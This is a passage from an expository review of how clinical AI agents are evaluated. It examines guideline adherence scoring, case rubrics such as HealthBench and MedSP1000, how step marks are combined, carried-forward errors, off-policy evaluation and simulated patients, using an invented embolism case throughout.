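The study's most important limit for a case like the invented man's is that its scenarios required little searching of old records. Patient actors can report a past drug reaction if asked, but the study provides little evidence on whether AMIE would find one in a discharge summary. AMIE's underlying model dates from 2024, so newer systems may do better.

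### When following the guideline is wrong

The guidelines for the invented man's two conditions conflict. The embolism guideline favors a form of heparin, but the hematology guideline rules it out because of his recent reaction. MEGA-CDP builds each case from one guideline and instructs the agent not to use outside knowledge. If the reference path came only from the embolism guideline, agent A's heparin would be scored as correct and agent B's fondaparinux as an error.

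That conflict is easy to resolve because one guideline describes an exception to the other. Suppose the man also had a stomach ulcer that bled last week. The embolism is a reason to give an anticoagulant now, but the ulcer is a reason to wait. Someone has to compare the two risks for this patient, because a path from either guideline would account for only one of them. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* lists the same limitation, that guidelines may not suit complex patients with several diseases.

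The AMIE study handled this better because many of its scenarios included several diseases that required trade-offs in treatment. AMIE read an average of six guideline documents at once, and the specialists could also judge the plan as a whole.

Guidelines also go out of date. Tan and colleagues' collection ends in August 2025, before the 2026 American embolism guideline appeared. An agent that follows newer advice could lose points on an older benchmark. Benchmark developers therefore need to date their reference answers and replace them when the guidance changes.

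Regional differences are easier to handle if the case makes clear where the patient is. Liévin and colleagues note that a clinic could replace AMIE's British guidelines with those of the World Health Organization. A benchmark could similarly test one case against several countries' guidelines. An agent that gave the same answer even where the guidelines differ would probably be relying on what it learned in training rather than on the guidelines provided.

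Justified departures from guidelines are the hardest problem for this kind of scoring. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices. A strict adherence score could therefore rank a novice above an expert. They also cite evidence that putting guidelines into practice is associated with better care and can reduce deaths among patients with complex chronic illness. Following the guideline is therefore a sensible default, but an agent should be able to earn credit for a justified departure.

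A benchmark could build on the AMIE study's form, where evaluators recorded whether and how the plan intentionally departed from a guideline, and what other plans would be acceptable. The benchmark could give credit for a departure if the agent names the recommendation it is rejecting and cites a fact from the trajectory that makes that recommendation unsuitable, and if physicians who don't know which agent wrote the plan accept the alternative. For example, Agent B could write that it avoided heparin because of the reaction six weeks ago and chose fondaparinux because the man's kidneys work normally.

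A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any decision, so the benchmark should also test whether the stated reason affected the decision. It could run the case again without the old discharge summary that records the reaction to heparin. Agent B should then choose an ordinary treatment for an embolism. If it still avoids heparin and gives a different reason, the reaction probably wasn't why it avoided heparin the first time.

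The score could then be

guideline score = (decisions that follow the guideline + departures with an accepted reason) ÷ (all decisions scored)

If justified departures count as correct, an agent that follows the guideline on seven of ten decisions and has good reasons for two of its three departures would score 90% instead of 70%.

This formula would still give agent A credit for heparin if the benchmark used only the embolism guideline. To prevent that, physicians would have to find and mark, before the test, the decisions where following the guideline would harm the patient, and the benchmark would have to count following it there as an error. In this man's case, the only clue to the harm is in an old discharge summary.

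## Scoring with checklists and rubrics

A guideline covers everyone with a disease, so it can miss details that matter for a particular patient. Experts can instead write a rubric for a single case, listing criteria and the points for each. A person or a judge model then uses the rubric to score the agent's reply or its whole trajectory. For the invented man with the embolism, the rubric could include a penalty for giving heparin.

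### An old problem in medical exams

Medical exams have used such lists for decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, many included paper cases called patient management problems. The candidate read a short opening, chose questions, tests and treatments from a long menu, and uncovered the result of each choice. Choices earned or lost points. Candidates could get hints from the menu, and one who chose many reasonable options could outscore one who went straight to the right ones.

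Step 3, the last exam for a US medical license, has included computer-based case simulations since 1999. The candidate types orders instead of choosing them from a menu, and moves a clock forward while the patient gets better or worse. Unnecessary or dangerous orders can lower the score, as can good orders that come too late.

A checklist can give experienced doctors lower scores than students. In a 1999 study by Brian Hodges and colleagues, 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 experienced family doctors each interviewed two actors playing patients. An examiner filled in a yes-or-no checklist and also rated the interview as a whole. The experienced doctors got the best overall ratings but the worst checklist scores. A likely reason is that experts recognize a pattern early and ask fewer questions, so they lose points on a checklist that credits every question.

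### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known rubric test of medical AI, in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 5,000 conversations about health and that 262 physicians helped build it. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation.

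A criterion might ask for a particular fact or for the absence of jargon. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward correct or helpful behavior, and negative points penalize misinformation or harmful advice. The judge model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, yes or no. To meet a negative criterion is to do the bad thing it describes. Then

conversation score = (points for all criteria met, positive and negative) ÷ (total of the positive points)

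The overall score is the average across conversations, so a conversation with three criteria counts as much as one with 20.

Published descriptions differ on whether a score can fall below zero. The code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises any negative score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows OpenAI's protocol, lets a single conversation score below zero. This matters for safety because, if negative scores are raised to zero, a seriously harmful reply may score the same as an empty one.

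HealthBench scores a single reply rather than a whole course of care. OpenAI, as quoted by HTN, describes the task as giving "the best possible response to the user's last message". The preceding messages are fixed in advance, so the model does not choose which questions were asked. It orders no tests and gets no information about how its advice affected the patient. It can earn points for asking about missing information, but the test ends before anyone answers.

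HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor, is closer to clinical work but keeps this format. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes 525 cases in which the model writes the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. The score is adjusted for length because longer replies can influence automated marking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-based system scored 59.0 at launch, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

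OpenAI wrote HealthBench and also sells the system being tested. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and also informs how ChatGPT answers. OpenAI's models may therefore fit its rubrics partly because similar physicians shaped both. How the test is configured can also change the scores. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the model's HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had misconfigured the test.

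### Agents A and B under a rubric

A rubric in HealthBench's style for the invented man might have four criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the embolism | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Orders a CT angiogram | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Checks for earlier drug reactions | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives heparin | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 of 20 (25%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Without the heparin criterion, agent A would get 15 of 20, or 75%, which would look decent even though the agent may have killed its patient.

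The size of the penalty is a judgment. With a penalty of −5, agent A would score 50%, and with −15 it would score zero. HealthBench's largest penalty is −10, so a single fatal mistake can cancel at most one of the highest-scoring good steps.

Adding up points can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent C opened the old discharge summary, read about the reaction and gave heparin anyway. It would get 10 of 20, twice agent A's total, even though it ignored a warning that agent A never saw. To prevent this, the rubric would have to give credit for checking only when the agent acts on what it finds.

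The wording of a criterion also affects the score. If the physicians had written "avoids heparin" for +10 instead of "gives heparin" for −10, Agent A would get 15 of 30, or 50%, and an agent that ended the case immediately would get 10 of 30. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which uses 299 simulated scenarios, has criteria of this kind, such as avoiding an unnecessary referral to urgent care. To stop agents from collecting these points by quitting, it gives every criterion a 1, the lowest mark, when a conversation ends prematurely.

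A rubric can also attach the penalty to the criterion itself. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), most parts of the rubric give full points for meeting a criterion, half for partly meeting it and none for an omission. An error loses half the points. With four equal criteria (the diagnosis, the scan, the earlier reaction and the choice of anticoagulant), agent A would get

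(1 + 1 + 0 − 0.5) ÷ 4 = 38%

An agent that did the same but chose no drug would get 50%, so a wrong drug lowers the score more than a missing one. This way, the experts don't have to anticipate each mistake. But the penalty is always half a criterion, whether the error is a slightly low dose or a fatal drug.

### MedSP1000: marking a whole encounter

In June 2026, Liang, Qiu and colleagues in Shanghai released MedSP1000, a benchmark that applies rubrics to full trajectories (*Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*). It draws on MedEdPORTAL, where medical educators publish peer-reviewed teaching materials. Many of these are scripts for standardized patients, actors who learn to play the same patient in the same way for every student. The scripts come with the educators' own marking criteria. MedSP1000 has 1,638 cases and 24,602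 criteria, about 15 per case.

Codex, an OpenAI agent running on GPT-5.5, divides the files for each case into four packets. The agent under test gets the opening information, the simulated patient gets the script, a controller gets the test results and later events, and the judge model gets the criteria. Codex makes each packet by copying the original files and deleting what that role must not see, which preserves the educators' wording and leaves less room for it to invent details. Twelve clinicians checked 100 of the converted cases and rated them 4.78 out of 5 on average.

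At each turn, the agent can speak to the patient and list actions. The controller returns a result if the source material has one, and otherwise marks the request as unsupported. When the agent reports that it has finished with the current situation, the controller moves the case to the next stage, which may be a sudden deterioration. There is no limit on turns. At the end, the judge model reads the trajectory and marks each criterion as met or not met:

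completion rate = (criteria met) ÷ (all criteria in the case)

Every criterion has the same weight, and there are no negative points. If the invented man's rubric had only its three positive criteria, agent A would score 67%. The heparin would not lower its score unless the educators had also written a criterion for choosing a safe drug.

| Model | All criteria | Patient care | Practice-based learning |
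|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4% | 67.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4% | 62.9% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.6% | 63.1% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 51.5% | 55.6% | 27.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 40.0% | 47.9% | 17.1% |
| MedGemma | 39.5% | 44.6% | 19.0% |

These percentages pool the criteria from all cases, so a case with a long checklist counts for more. Liang and colleagues name the average across cases as their main measure, but the 60.4% in their summary is the pooled figure. On the 100 cases that clinicians checked, GPT-5.5 met 64.4% of the pooled criteria but averaged 70.6% per case.

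All the models did worst on practice-based learning, which covers behaviors such as admitting an error or recognizing the limits of one's knowledge without being prompted. Some of these criteria probably suit a student in a teaching session better than an agent treating a patient, so the low scores are hard to interpret.

One stroke case shows how specific the criteria can be. GPT-5.5 met 13 of the 14 patient-care criteria and correctly decided to give alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots. It lost a point for giving 20 mg of labetalol, which lowers blood pressure, when the criterion called for 10 mg. Liang and colleagues describe 10 mg as the dose that guidelines require, but the American Heart Association's 2019 stroke guideline lists 10 to 20 mg. GPT-5.5 seems to have lost the point for an acceptable dose, which can happen when educators write down one right answer and a judge model applies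 it literally. GPT-5.5 received the same one-point penalty for not discussing the risks of alteplase, which can cause fatal bleeding.

The checklist was more useful in the case of a two-year-old with an altered mental state. Five copies of GPT-5.5, each playing a different specialist, voted three to two to end the case, although they had not yet given fluids or checked the child's blood sugar. A test that scored only the final diagnosis could have missed these omissions, but on MedSP1000 each one lowered the score.

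Liang and colleagues found no overall benefit from the panel of specialists. On the 100 checked cases, GPT-5.5 scored 67.1% alone and 68.0% with the panel. However, they also report 70.6% for GPT-5.5 alone on the same cases. If that figure comes from a second run with the same scoring, the difference between the two runs (3.5 points) is larger than the difference between using the panel and not using it (0.9 points).

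For most models, longer trajectories earned higher scores. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more thorough care, which is plausible because an agent that asks more questions will learn more. But an unnecessary question or test never lowers the completion rate, so the same trend would appear if agents were just doing more of everything. The trajectories also come from different cases, and some cases may be both longer and easier to score well on.

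### Google's video consultations

Two Google studies from 2026 used people rather than judge models to score video consultations. The smaller one, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), compared an agent called AI co-clinician with three primary care physicians on 20 scenarios. Ten resident doctors played the patients and scored each consultation, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each item on a case-specific rubric and 1 to 5 for general qualities such as the management plan.

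The general ratings were fairly close. The agent got 82% for its management plans and the physicians got 90%. The gaps were larger on the case rubrics, where the agent scored 67% to the physicians' 87% for spotting danger signs, and 69% to their 88% for treatment steps. In a depression case, for example, the agent did not adequately ask about self-harm.

This is almost the reverse of what Hodges and colleagues found. Shah and colleagues note that research in medical education had favored overall ratings. They observed that the physicians' fluency varied with their confidence about the condition, while the agent stayed articulate even when it left out important questions, which may explain the difference. So although a checklist may give an experienced doctor too little credit, an examiner who judges the overall impression may give an AI agent too much.

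The case rubrics were also more repeatable. For ten scenarios that two residents each played, the total rubric scores ranked the physicians and the two main AI systems very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.915 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation for how clearly the doctor explained things was only 0.144.

The rubrics distinguish "non-negotiable" safety items from items on which doctors can reasonably differ. But the scoring formula adds all the items together, so missing a safety item lowers the score no more than missing any other. A stricter rule would fail any consultation that missed a safety item, regardless of its total score.

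The larger study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), compared a video version of AMIE with ten American primary care physicians on 100 scenarios. Each scenario had its own 20-point rubric. Other physicians scored the recordings, giving full, half or no credit for each item.

| Part of the rubric | AMIE (Video) | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
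| History-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 68% |
| Overall | 83% | 68% |

AMIE's consultations averaged 8.9 minutes and the physicians' averaged 9.3, so longer conversations do not explain its lead. The gap was largest in perception and examination, where the physicians often asked questions instead of guiding the patient through physical maneuvers. Nagda and colleagues say that further research should establish how useful these maneuvers are relative to the time and effort they take. Some of AMIE's extra points are therefore for steps that may not have helped the patient, though this concern does not apply to its 12-point lead on treatment planning.

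The two studies reached different conclusions about whether AI outperforms physicians, but they used different systems, scenarios and physicians, so their percentages are not comparable. AMIE (Video) scored 87% on the 20 scenarios from the earlier study, where physicians had scored 85%. Its score came from simulated patients and a judge model, so it is weak evidence that the newer system would have outperformed the physicians in that study.

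### The dispute over long lists

The sharpest argument about rubrics concerns a paper that Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* on April 30, 2026. It tested OpenAI's o1 models on several kinds of written clinical problem. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that the model's median score on management cases was 89%, while physicians scored 34% with conventional resources and 41% with help from GPT-4.

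In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the critic allenlimd argues that the 89% comes mostly from listing things. One question in the management rubric asks how to investigate unexplained weight loss. It offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. A doctor who names the eight tests most likely to find the cause, at one point each, would get 8 of 19, or 42%. An agent that lists every item would get full marks, even if it also listed any number of tests the patient doesn't need.

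The critic acknowledges that another question, about antibiotics, gives zero points for clinically wrong choices. These choices still don't reduce the points an agent has already earned.

A separate part of the study, which scored the choice of tests from 0 to 2, has a similar weakness. One of the model's plans scored 1, meaning "helpful", although it proposed more than 30 tests for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. The tests included a bone marrow biopsy, which is painful and was of little use here.

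allenlimd also points to the pattern across the experiments. The model's lead was largest on the additive management rubric. It was small or absent on tasks that call for focused judgment, such as identifying the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The physicians' management scores came from an earlier publication, too, so differences in the graders or the study conditions may account for part of the gap.

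The critique is convincing about what the rubric fails to detect, but it does not establish how much of the 55-point gap comes from long lists. The physicians who had GPT-4 could have copied long lists from it, yet they scored only 41%. They may not have tried, or GPT-4's lists may have been worse, but having a model that can list many options was not enough for a high score.

The study's emergency department experiment measured whether the first diagnosis was correct, so the model had less room to benefit from listing. On 76 real patients at triage, o1 was right 67.1% of the time and two attending physicians 55.3% and 50.0%. With the full workup at admission, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%. These results support a real but much smaller lead in diagnosis and provide no evidence about treatment.

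In a passage that the critic quotes, Brodeur and colleagues caution that existing benchmarks may overstate how well models would perform on the messier data of real clinical work. But that caveat concerns the cases, and an additive rubric would reward long lists on messy data too.

Researchers could test whether longer lists explain the model's lead by allowing the model and the physicians the same number of orders, ranked by priority. If the model still led by about 55 points, list length would not be the cause. Adjusting scores for text length, as HealthBench Professional does, is less useful here than limiting or penalizing the number of orders, because 30 test names fit in a few lines.

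A flat deduction for every order outside the rubric would penalize good care that the experts forgot to list, though it would be simpler. For example, the invented man's rubric does not include a platelet count. If agent B ordered one before starting fondaparinux, it would lose points for a sensible check in a patient who recently had heparin-induced thrombocytopenia. To avoid this, someone would have to review each unlisted order, and if a judge model did the review, its mistakes would affect the score.

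## Judging a whole sequence of decisions

Most of the scores described so far combine marks for individual steps. The total can mislead even if every mark is right, because one harmful decision can outweigh all the others. Agent A asked about symptoms, ordered an ECG, a troponin test and a CT angiogram, named the embolism and gave heparin. Five of those six steps were acceptable, but the heparin could kill the patient.

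### Combining the marks

The simplest way to score a sequence of decisions is to average the marks for its steps. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, for example, scores a model's reasoning by the share of necessary steps it contains, with experts deciding which steps are necessary. A benchmark could instead use the lowest mark as the score for the whole sequence, or use the average but give zero to any case with a dangerous step.

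The table compares these rules for three agents that each take six steps. A good step gets 1, a poor but harmless one gets 0.5 and a dangerous one gets 0.

| Agent | Average | Lowest mark | Average, or 0 if any step is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: five good steps and heparin | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Five good steps and a needless test | 92% | 50% | 92% |
| Six poor but harmless steps | 50% | 50% | 50% |

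The average ranks agent A well above the agent with six poor steps, although only agent A endangered its patient. Scoring by the lowest mark corrects this, but it can't distinguish one needless test from six poor steps. The lowest mark also tends to fall as trajectories get longer, since every extra step is another chance for a poor one.

Failing a case for one dangerous step gives the most sensible ranking here. But someone has to decide which steps are dangerous, and that decision can change a case's score from 83% to zero. Heparin is easy to classify for this patient, but a dose slightly above the usual range is harder. A benchmark could show the effect of these decisions by reporting the share of cases with a dangerous step separately from the average score.

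All three rules also leave out the step agent A skipped, opening the old records. Adding it as a seventh step with a mark of 0 would lower the average to 71%. This would count one mistake twice, as the missing check and as the heparin that followed from it, although lowering the score for the skipped step seems fair.

Scores can also be weighted. The MedTraj method, described in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), adds up weighted marks for qualities such as coherence and subtracts penalties, the heaviest of them for invented medical claims. The researchers estimated how much each reasoning step contributed to the total and found that 15.3% of the steps provided most of the signal. This is a good reason not to weight steps equally. But the total measures the quality of written reasoning, so the steps that contribute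 most to it may not be the ones that matter most to a patient.

### A score drawn as an area

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, proposed the PrIME-LLM score, which is meant to reward balanced performance. They tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions fall into five groups: possible diagnoses, tests, final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous reasoning. They plotted each model's accuracy on a radar chart with one axis per group and joined the points into a polygon. The score is the polygon's area divided by the area for a model with 100% on every axis.

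Each pair of neighboring axes encloses a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies. If a, b, c, d and e are the accuracies in order around the chart, then

PrIME-LLM score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5

Consistent accuracy across groups can add little to the score. A model with 80% accuracy in every group scores 64%. A model with 100% in four groups and 0% in treatment has the same average accuracy and scores 60%.

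The order of the axes also changes the score. Suppose a model gets 100% in three groups and 0% in the other two. If the two weak groups are adjacent, two of the five products equal 1 and the score is 40%. If a strong group separates them, only one product equals 1 and the score is 20%. The model's answers are the same in both cases, and there is no medical reason to prefer one order. Averaging the score over every possible order would remove this effect and give the model 30%.

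Rao and colleagues point out that PrIME-LLM separates the models more widely than accuracy does, with scores from 0.64 to 0.78 compared with 0.81 to 0.90 for accuracy. Squaring alone could produce this wider spread, because the PrIME-LLM formula squares the accuracy of any model that is equally accurate in every group, and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures also ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so PrIME-LLM adds little to a comparison of these models.

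The study's failure rate is more informative. It is the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly, and it was often above 80% for questions about possible diagnoses. Accuracy on those questions was only about eight points lower than on questions about tests, so the accuracy score must have included partial credit for incomplete lists. Whether partial credit makes sense depends on what is missing. A breathless patient may come to no harm if the list omits a rare lung disease, but could die if it omits an embolism.

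### Mistakes that carry forward

In the MSD Manual cases, the next part is the same whatever the model answers. CLINENV also corrects the agent's course between stages, so agent A would never have to deal with the effects of its heparin. Correction lets every agent start each stage from the same point and keeps agents from losing marks twice for one mistake. But a benchmark that corrects agents this way can't show whether they notice their own errors.

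*MedChain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 12,163 cases from a Chinese medical website. The agent chooses a hospital department, takes a history, interprets medical images, makes a diagnosis and plans treatment. Its output at each stage, including any mistakes, becomes part of the input to the next. To measure the effect of carrying mistakes forward, the researchers also ran a version that gave the agent the correct answer from the previous stage. Scores run from 0 to 1.

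| System | Diagnosis, own mistakes kept | Diagnosis, corrected input | Treatment, own mistakes kept | Treatment, corrected input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.416 | 0.452 | 0.393 | 0.442 |
| MDAgent | 0.396 | 0.450 | 0.362 | 0.442 |
| MedAgent | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.367 | 0.446 |
| MedChain-Agent | 0.480 | 0.481 | 0.461 | 0.474 |
| InternVL2 | 0.438 | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.290 |

Giving systems the correct answer from the previous stage usually improved their scores, but by eight points at most, and no system reached 0.5 on either task. These older systems therefore seem to have lost most of their marks because of errors in the stage itself rather than earlier mistakes.

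InternVL2's large drop in treatment is probably a reporting error. In the paper's main results, it scores 0.290 for treatment when its own mistakes are kept, the same figure listed here for corrected input.

Liu and colleagues also followed 2,362 cases and counted how many were still correct after each stage. The count falls from stage to stage, but it would fall even if the errors were independent, because a case that has gone wrong is excluded from every later count.

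The same arithmetic makes long trajectories look alarming. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of getting ten in a row right is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

or 60%. Independence is doubtful, though, because errors tend to cluster in hard cases. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in half of its cases and gets 90% of steps right in the other half. It is still right on 95% of steps overall, but the share of ten-step cases without a mistake is now (1 + 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 2, or 67%. Benchmarks can avoid the assumption by counting the flawless cases directly.

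A flawless record is also a stricter standard than good care, since doctors often start with the wrong suspicion and change their minds when a scan comes back. The share of flawless cases also can't measure how much damage carried-forward mistakes do. A benchmark that corrects errors and one that keeps them differ only after the agent's first mistake, so the expected share of flawless cases is the same in both.

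What happens afterward is easier to compare if every agent faces the same mistake. MedTraj plants errors in written reasoning, and in some tests places the misleading part before the correct part or after it. A clinical benchmark could do something similar with actions. Each agent would take over the care of the invented man after someone else had given him heparin, and would have to notice the falling platelet count, stop the drug and choose another. The score would be

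recovery rate = (planted mistakes repaired in time) ÷ (all planted mistakes)

### The outcome nobody observed

The quality of a course of care depends partly on how the patient did. A hospital record shows this only for the care the patient received. If the team gave argatroban and the man recovered, the record doesn't show how he would have done on agent B's fondaparinux. Benchmarks that score agreement with recorded care avoid this problem because they don't need to estimate that outcome.

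Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the missing outcome from other patients. A policy is a rule for choosing treatment from what is known about a patient. The method takes records of patients whom doctors treated under their own policy, and gives more weight to those whose treatment the agent would also have chosen. For each patient,

weight = the product, over all decisions, of (agent's probability of choosing the recorded treatment ÷ doctors' probability of choosing it)

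estimated outcome = (sum of weight × outcome) ÷ (number of patients)

Suppose doctors treated 100 patients like the invented man, giving argatroban to 80 and fondaparinux to 20. Agent B always chooses fondaparinux. The 80 argatroban records get a weight of 0, and each fondaparinux record gets 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. If 18 of those 20 patients survived, the estimated survival under agent B's policy is 5 × 18 ÷ 100, or 90%.

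This works tolerably for one decision but leaves few usable records when there are many. If the agent always makes one definite choice and agrees with the doctors half the time, independently at each decision, the chance of matching all ten decisions in a record is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024. A database of 65,000 patients would then contain about 63 usable records.

In real data, very few patients may have received exactly the treatment a policy recommends. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, a policy had to choose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained one policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that lead to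 rewards, here the patient's survival. On average, its recommendations exactly matched the treatment of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167.

The patients whose treatment matched the learned policy also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay has fewer decisions on which to disagree. One estimation method ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above the doctors' own policy, because the only matching records came from patients who had needed neither treatment and were less ill to begin with.

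*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem and rejects off-policy evaluation for sepsis altogether. Because doctors almost never withhold treatment from critically ill patients, a policy that did would match the recorded treatment of very few patients who died, so its estimated results could look excellent.

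A policy can't be judged reliably by whether patients survived more often when their doctors happened to give the dose it recommended. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a useless policy can appear to work. In the sepsis data, patients did survive more often when the doses matched, but Gottesman and colleagues found much the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone.

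*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a short guide, suggests that readers of such studies ask whether the system had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patient histories actually contributed to the estimate, and whether the system would behave as intended in future use. Agent A's case shows why the first question matters. If the data left out the old discharge summary, the calculation would compare this man with ordinary embolism patients on heparin, most of whom do well, and agent A's choice would look safe.

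Including the summary would create a different problem, because doctors almost never give heparin to someone who had this reaction six weeks ago. If they did so in one case in 100, each of those records would have a weight of 100, and a single patient who happened to survive could dominate the estimate.

Off-policy evaluation is therefore least informative where an agent departs from normal practice, and those departures are often what a benchmark most needs to assess. The team behind the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment system, acknowledged this in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They wrote that where the system and the doctors differ, the records support few conclusions, whichever was right. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the method is most reliable for refining existing practice rather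 than discovering new treatments.

Clinicians could fill some of the gap in the records by estimating what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) adds such estimates to the records. On a sepsis simulator, with ideal estimates, the method ranked policies almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.995). Real clinicians' estimates would be less accurate, and the result would depend partly on opinion instead of observed outcomes.

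### Patients who respond to treatment

A simulation can show an outcome for any treatment, because a program calculates how the patient changes after each action. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a training simulation for clinicians with a three-dimensional patient and a default limit of 20 minutes. The clock keeps running while the model thinks, and the patient can get worse in the meantime.

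The agent worked through each of four acute scenarios 60 times: low blood sugar at home, pneumonia, stroke and heart failure. The researchers compared its runs with 14,691 runs by medical students and one run of each scenario by an emergency physician. The table covers the three emergency-room scenarios.

| Measure | Agent | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Diagnosis matched the reference | 82.8% | 83.6% |
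| Average time | 303 seconds | 484 seconds |
| Recommended conversation carried out | 22% | 62% |

The gap in completed cases understates the agent's lead, because most of the student runs were on the stroke case, which students found easiest. After adjusting for this, Meincke and colleagues put the gap at about 20 points. But part of that lead may come from the controls, because software pressed the buttons for the agent while people had to find their way through menus. The emergency physician, who has decades of experience, spent most of the heart failure case in the menus and ran out of time.

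In the pneumonia scenario, the agent completed 88.3% of its runs but gave the reference diagnosis in only 55%, while students gave it in 94%. The agent therefore completed at least a third of its runs with a different diagnosis. It often chose sepsis, which it attributed to pneumonia in its written reasoning. A score based on the final diagnosis could fail those runs even though the agent had given oxygen, fluids and antibiotics.

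However, an agent can complete a case before the patient has recovered. In one pneumonia run, the patient's heart rate was still dangerously high when the agent called a lung specialist, and the simulator ended the case as a success. The low blood sugar case ends once the patient's sugar has risen and the user has called an ambulance. Completion therefore depends partly on taking the required actions before the patient collapses.

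In BodyInteract, the agent handles one patient at a time. *Asclepius* tests agents in the Clinical Environment Simulator, which runs a six-hour emergency shift with 12 patients, four beds, six nurses and the agent as the only physician. Each turn lasts five simulated minutes. A severely ill patient has a hidden deadline of 30 to 60 minutes. After that, the patient's vital signs worsen until the agent has taken the required actions, so time spent on one patient can harm another.

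A judge model scores diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness and the choice of where the patient goes next, each from 1 to 5. A baseline agent using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.39 for diagnosis but only 2.94 for critical actions and 3.34 for timeliness. It did not give disease-specific treatment to 19% of the patients it had diagnosed correctly.

The baseline agent also treated patients less thoroughly as the shift went on. In the first two hours, it discharged, admitted or transferred 16% of patients after ordering at most one treatment, compared with 57% in the last two hours. For an improved version with a revised instruction manual, a treatment reference and separate sub-agents for recurring decisions, the share rose from 10% to 12% on the same patients. The baseline agent's increase therefore probably did not happen only because later patients needed less treatment. A benchmark that presents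 one patient at a time would miss this problem.

The simulator's overall score is the average of the four marks, so it has the same problem we saw with agent A. If an agent misses required actions, its timeliness mark can't exceed 3. But an agent that makes the right diagnosis and chooses the right ward, yet gives none of the required treatment, could still earn marks of 5, 1, 3 and 5, for an overall score of 3.5.

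### What validates the simulated body?

In the Clinical Environment Simulator, GPT-4.1 generates the changes in vital signs, the examination findings and the test results. It was also the main judge, so the simulation and the scoring could share the same mistakes. Four other judge models also rated the improved agent higher, but they judged it on the same simulated patients, so their agreement is no evidence that the physiology is right.

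Under the rule for deterioration, a patient past the deadline recovers when the agent completes the actions on the case's answer key, so recovery isn't independent evidence that the treatment was good. The invented man would get better on agent A's heparin if the key required an anticoagulant and the program did not model his earlier reaction. He would get worse on agent B's fondaparinux if the key required argatroban and the program did not accept a substitute.

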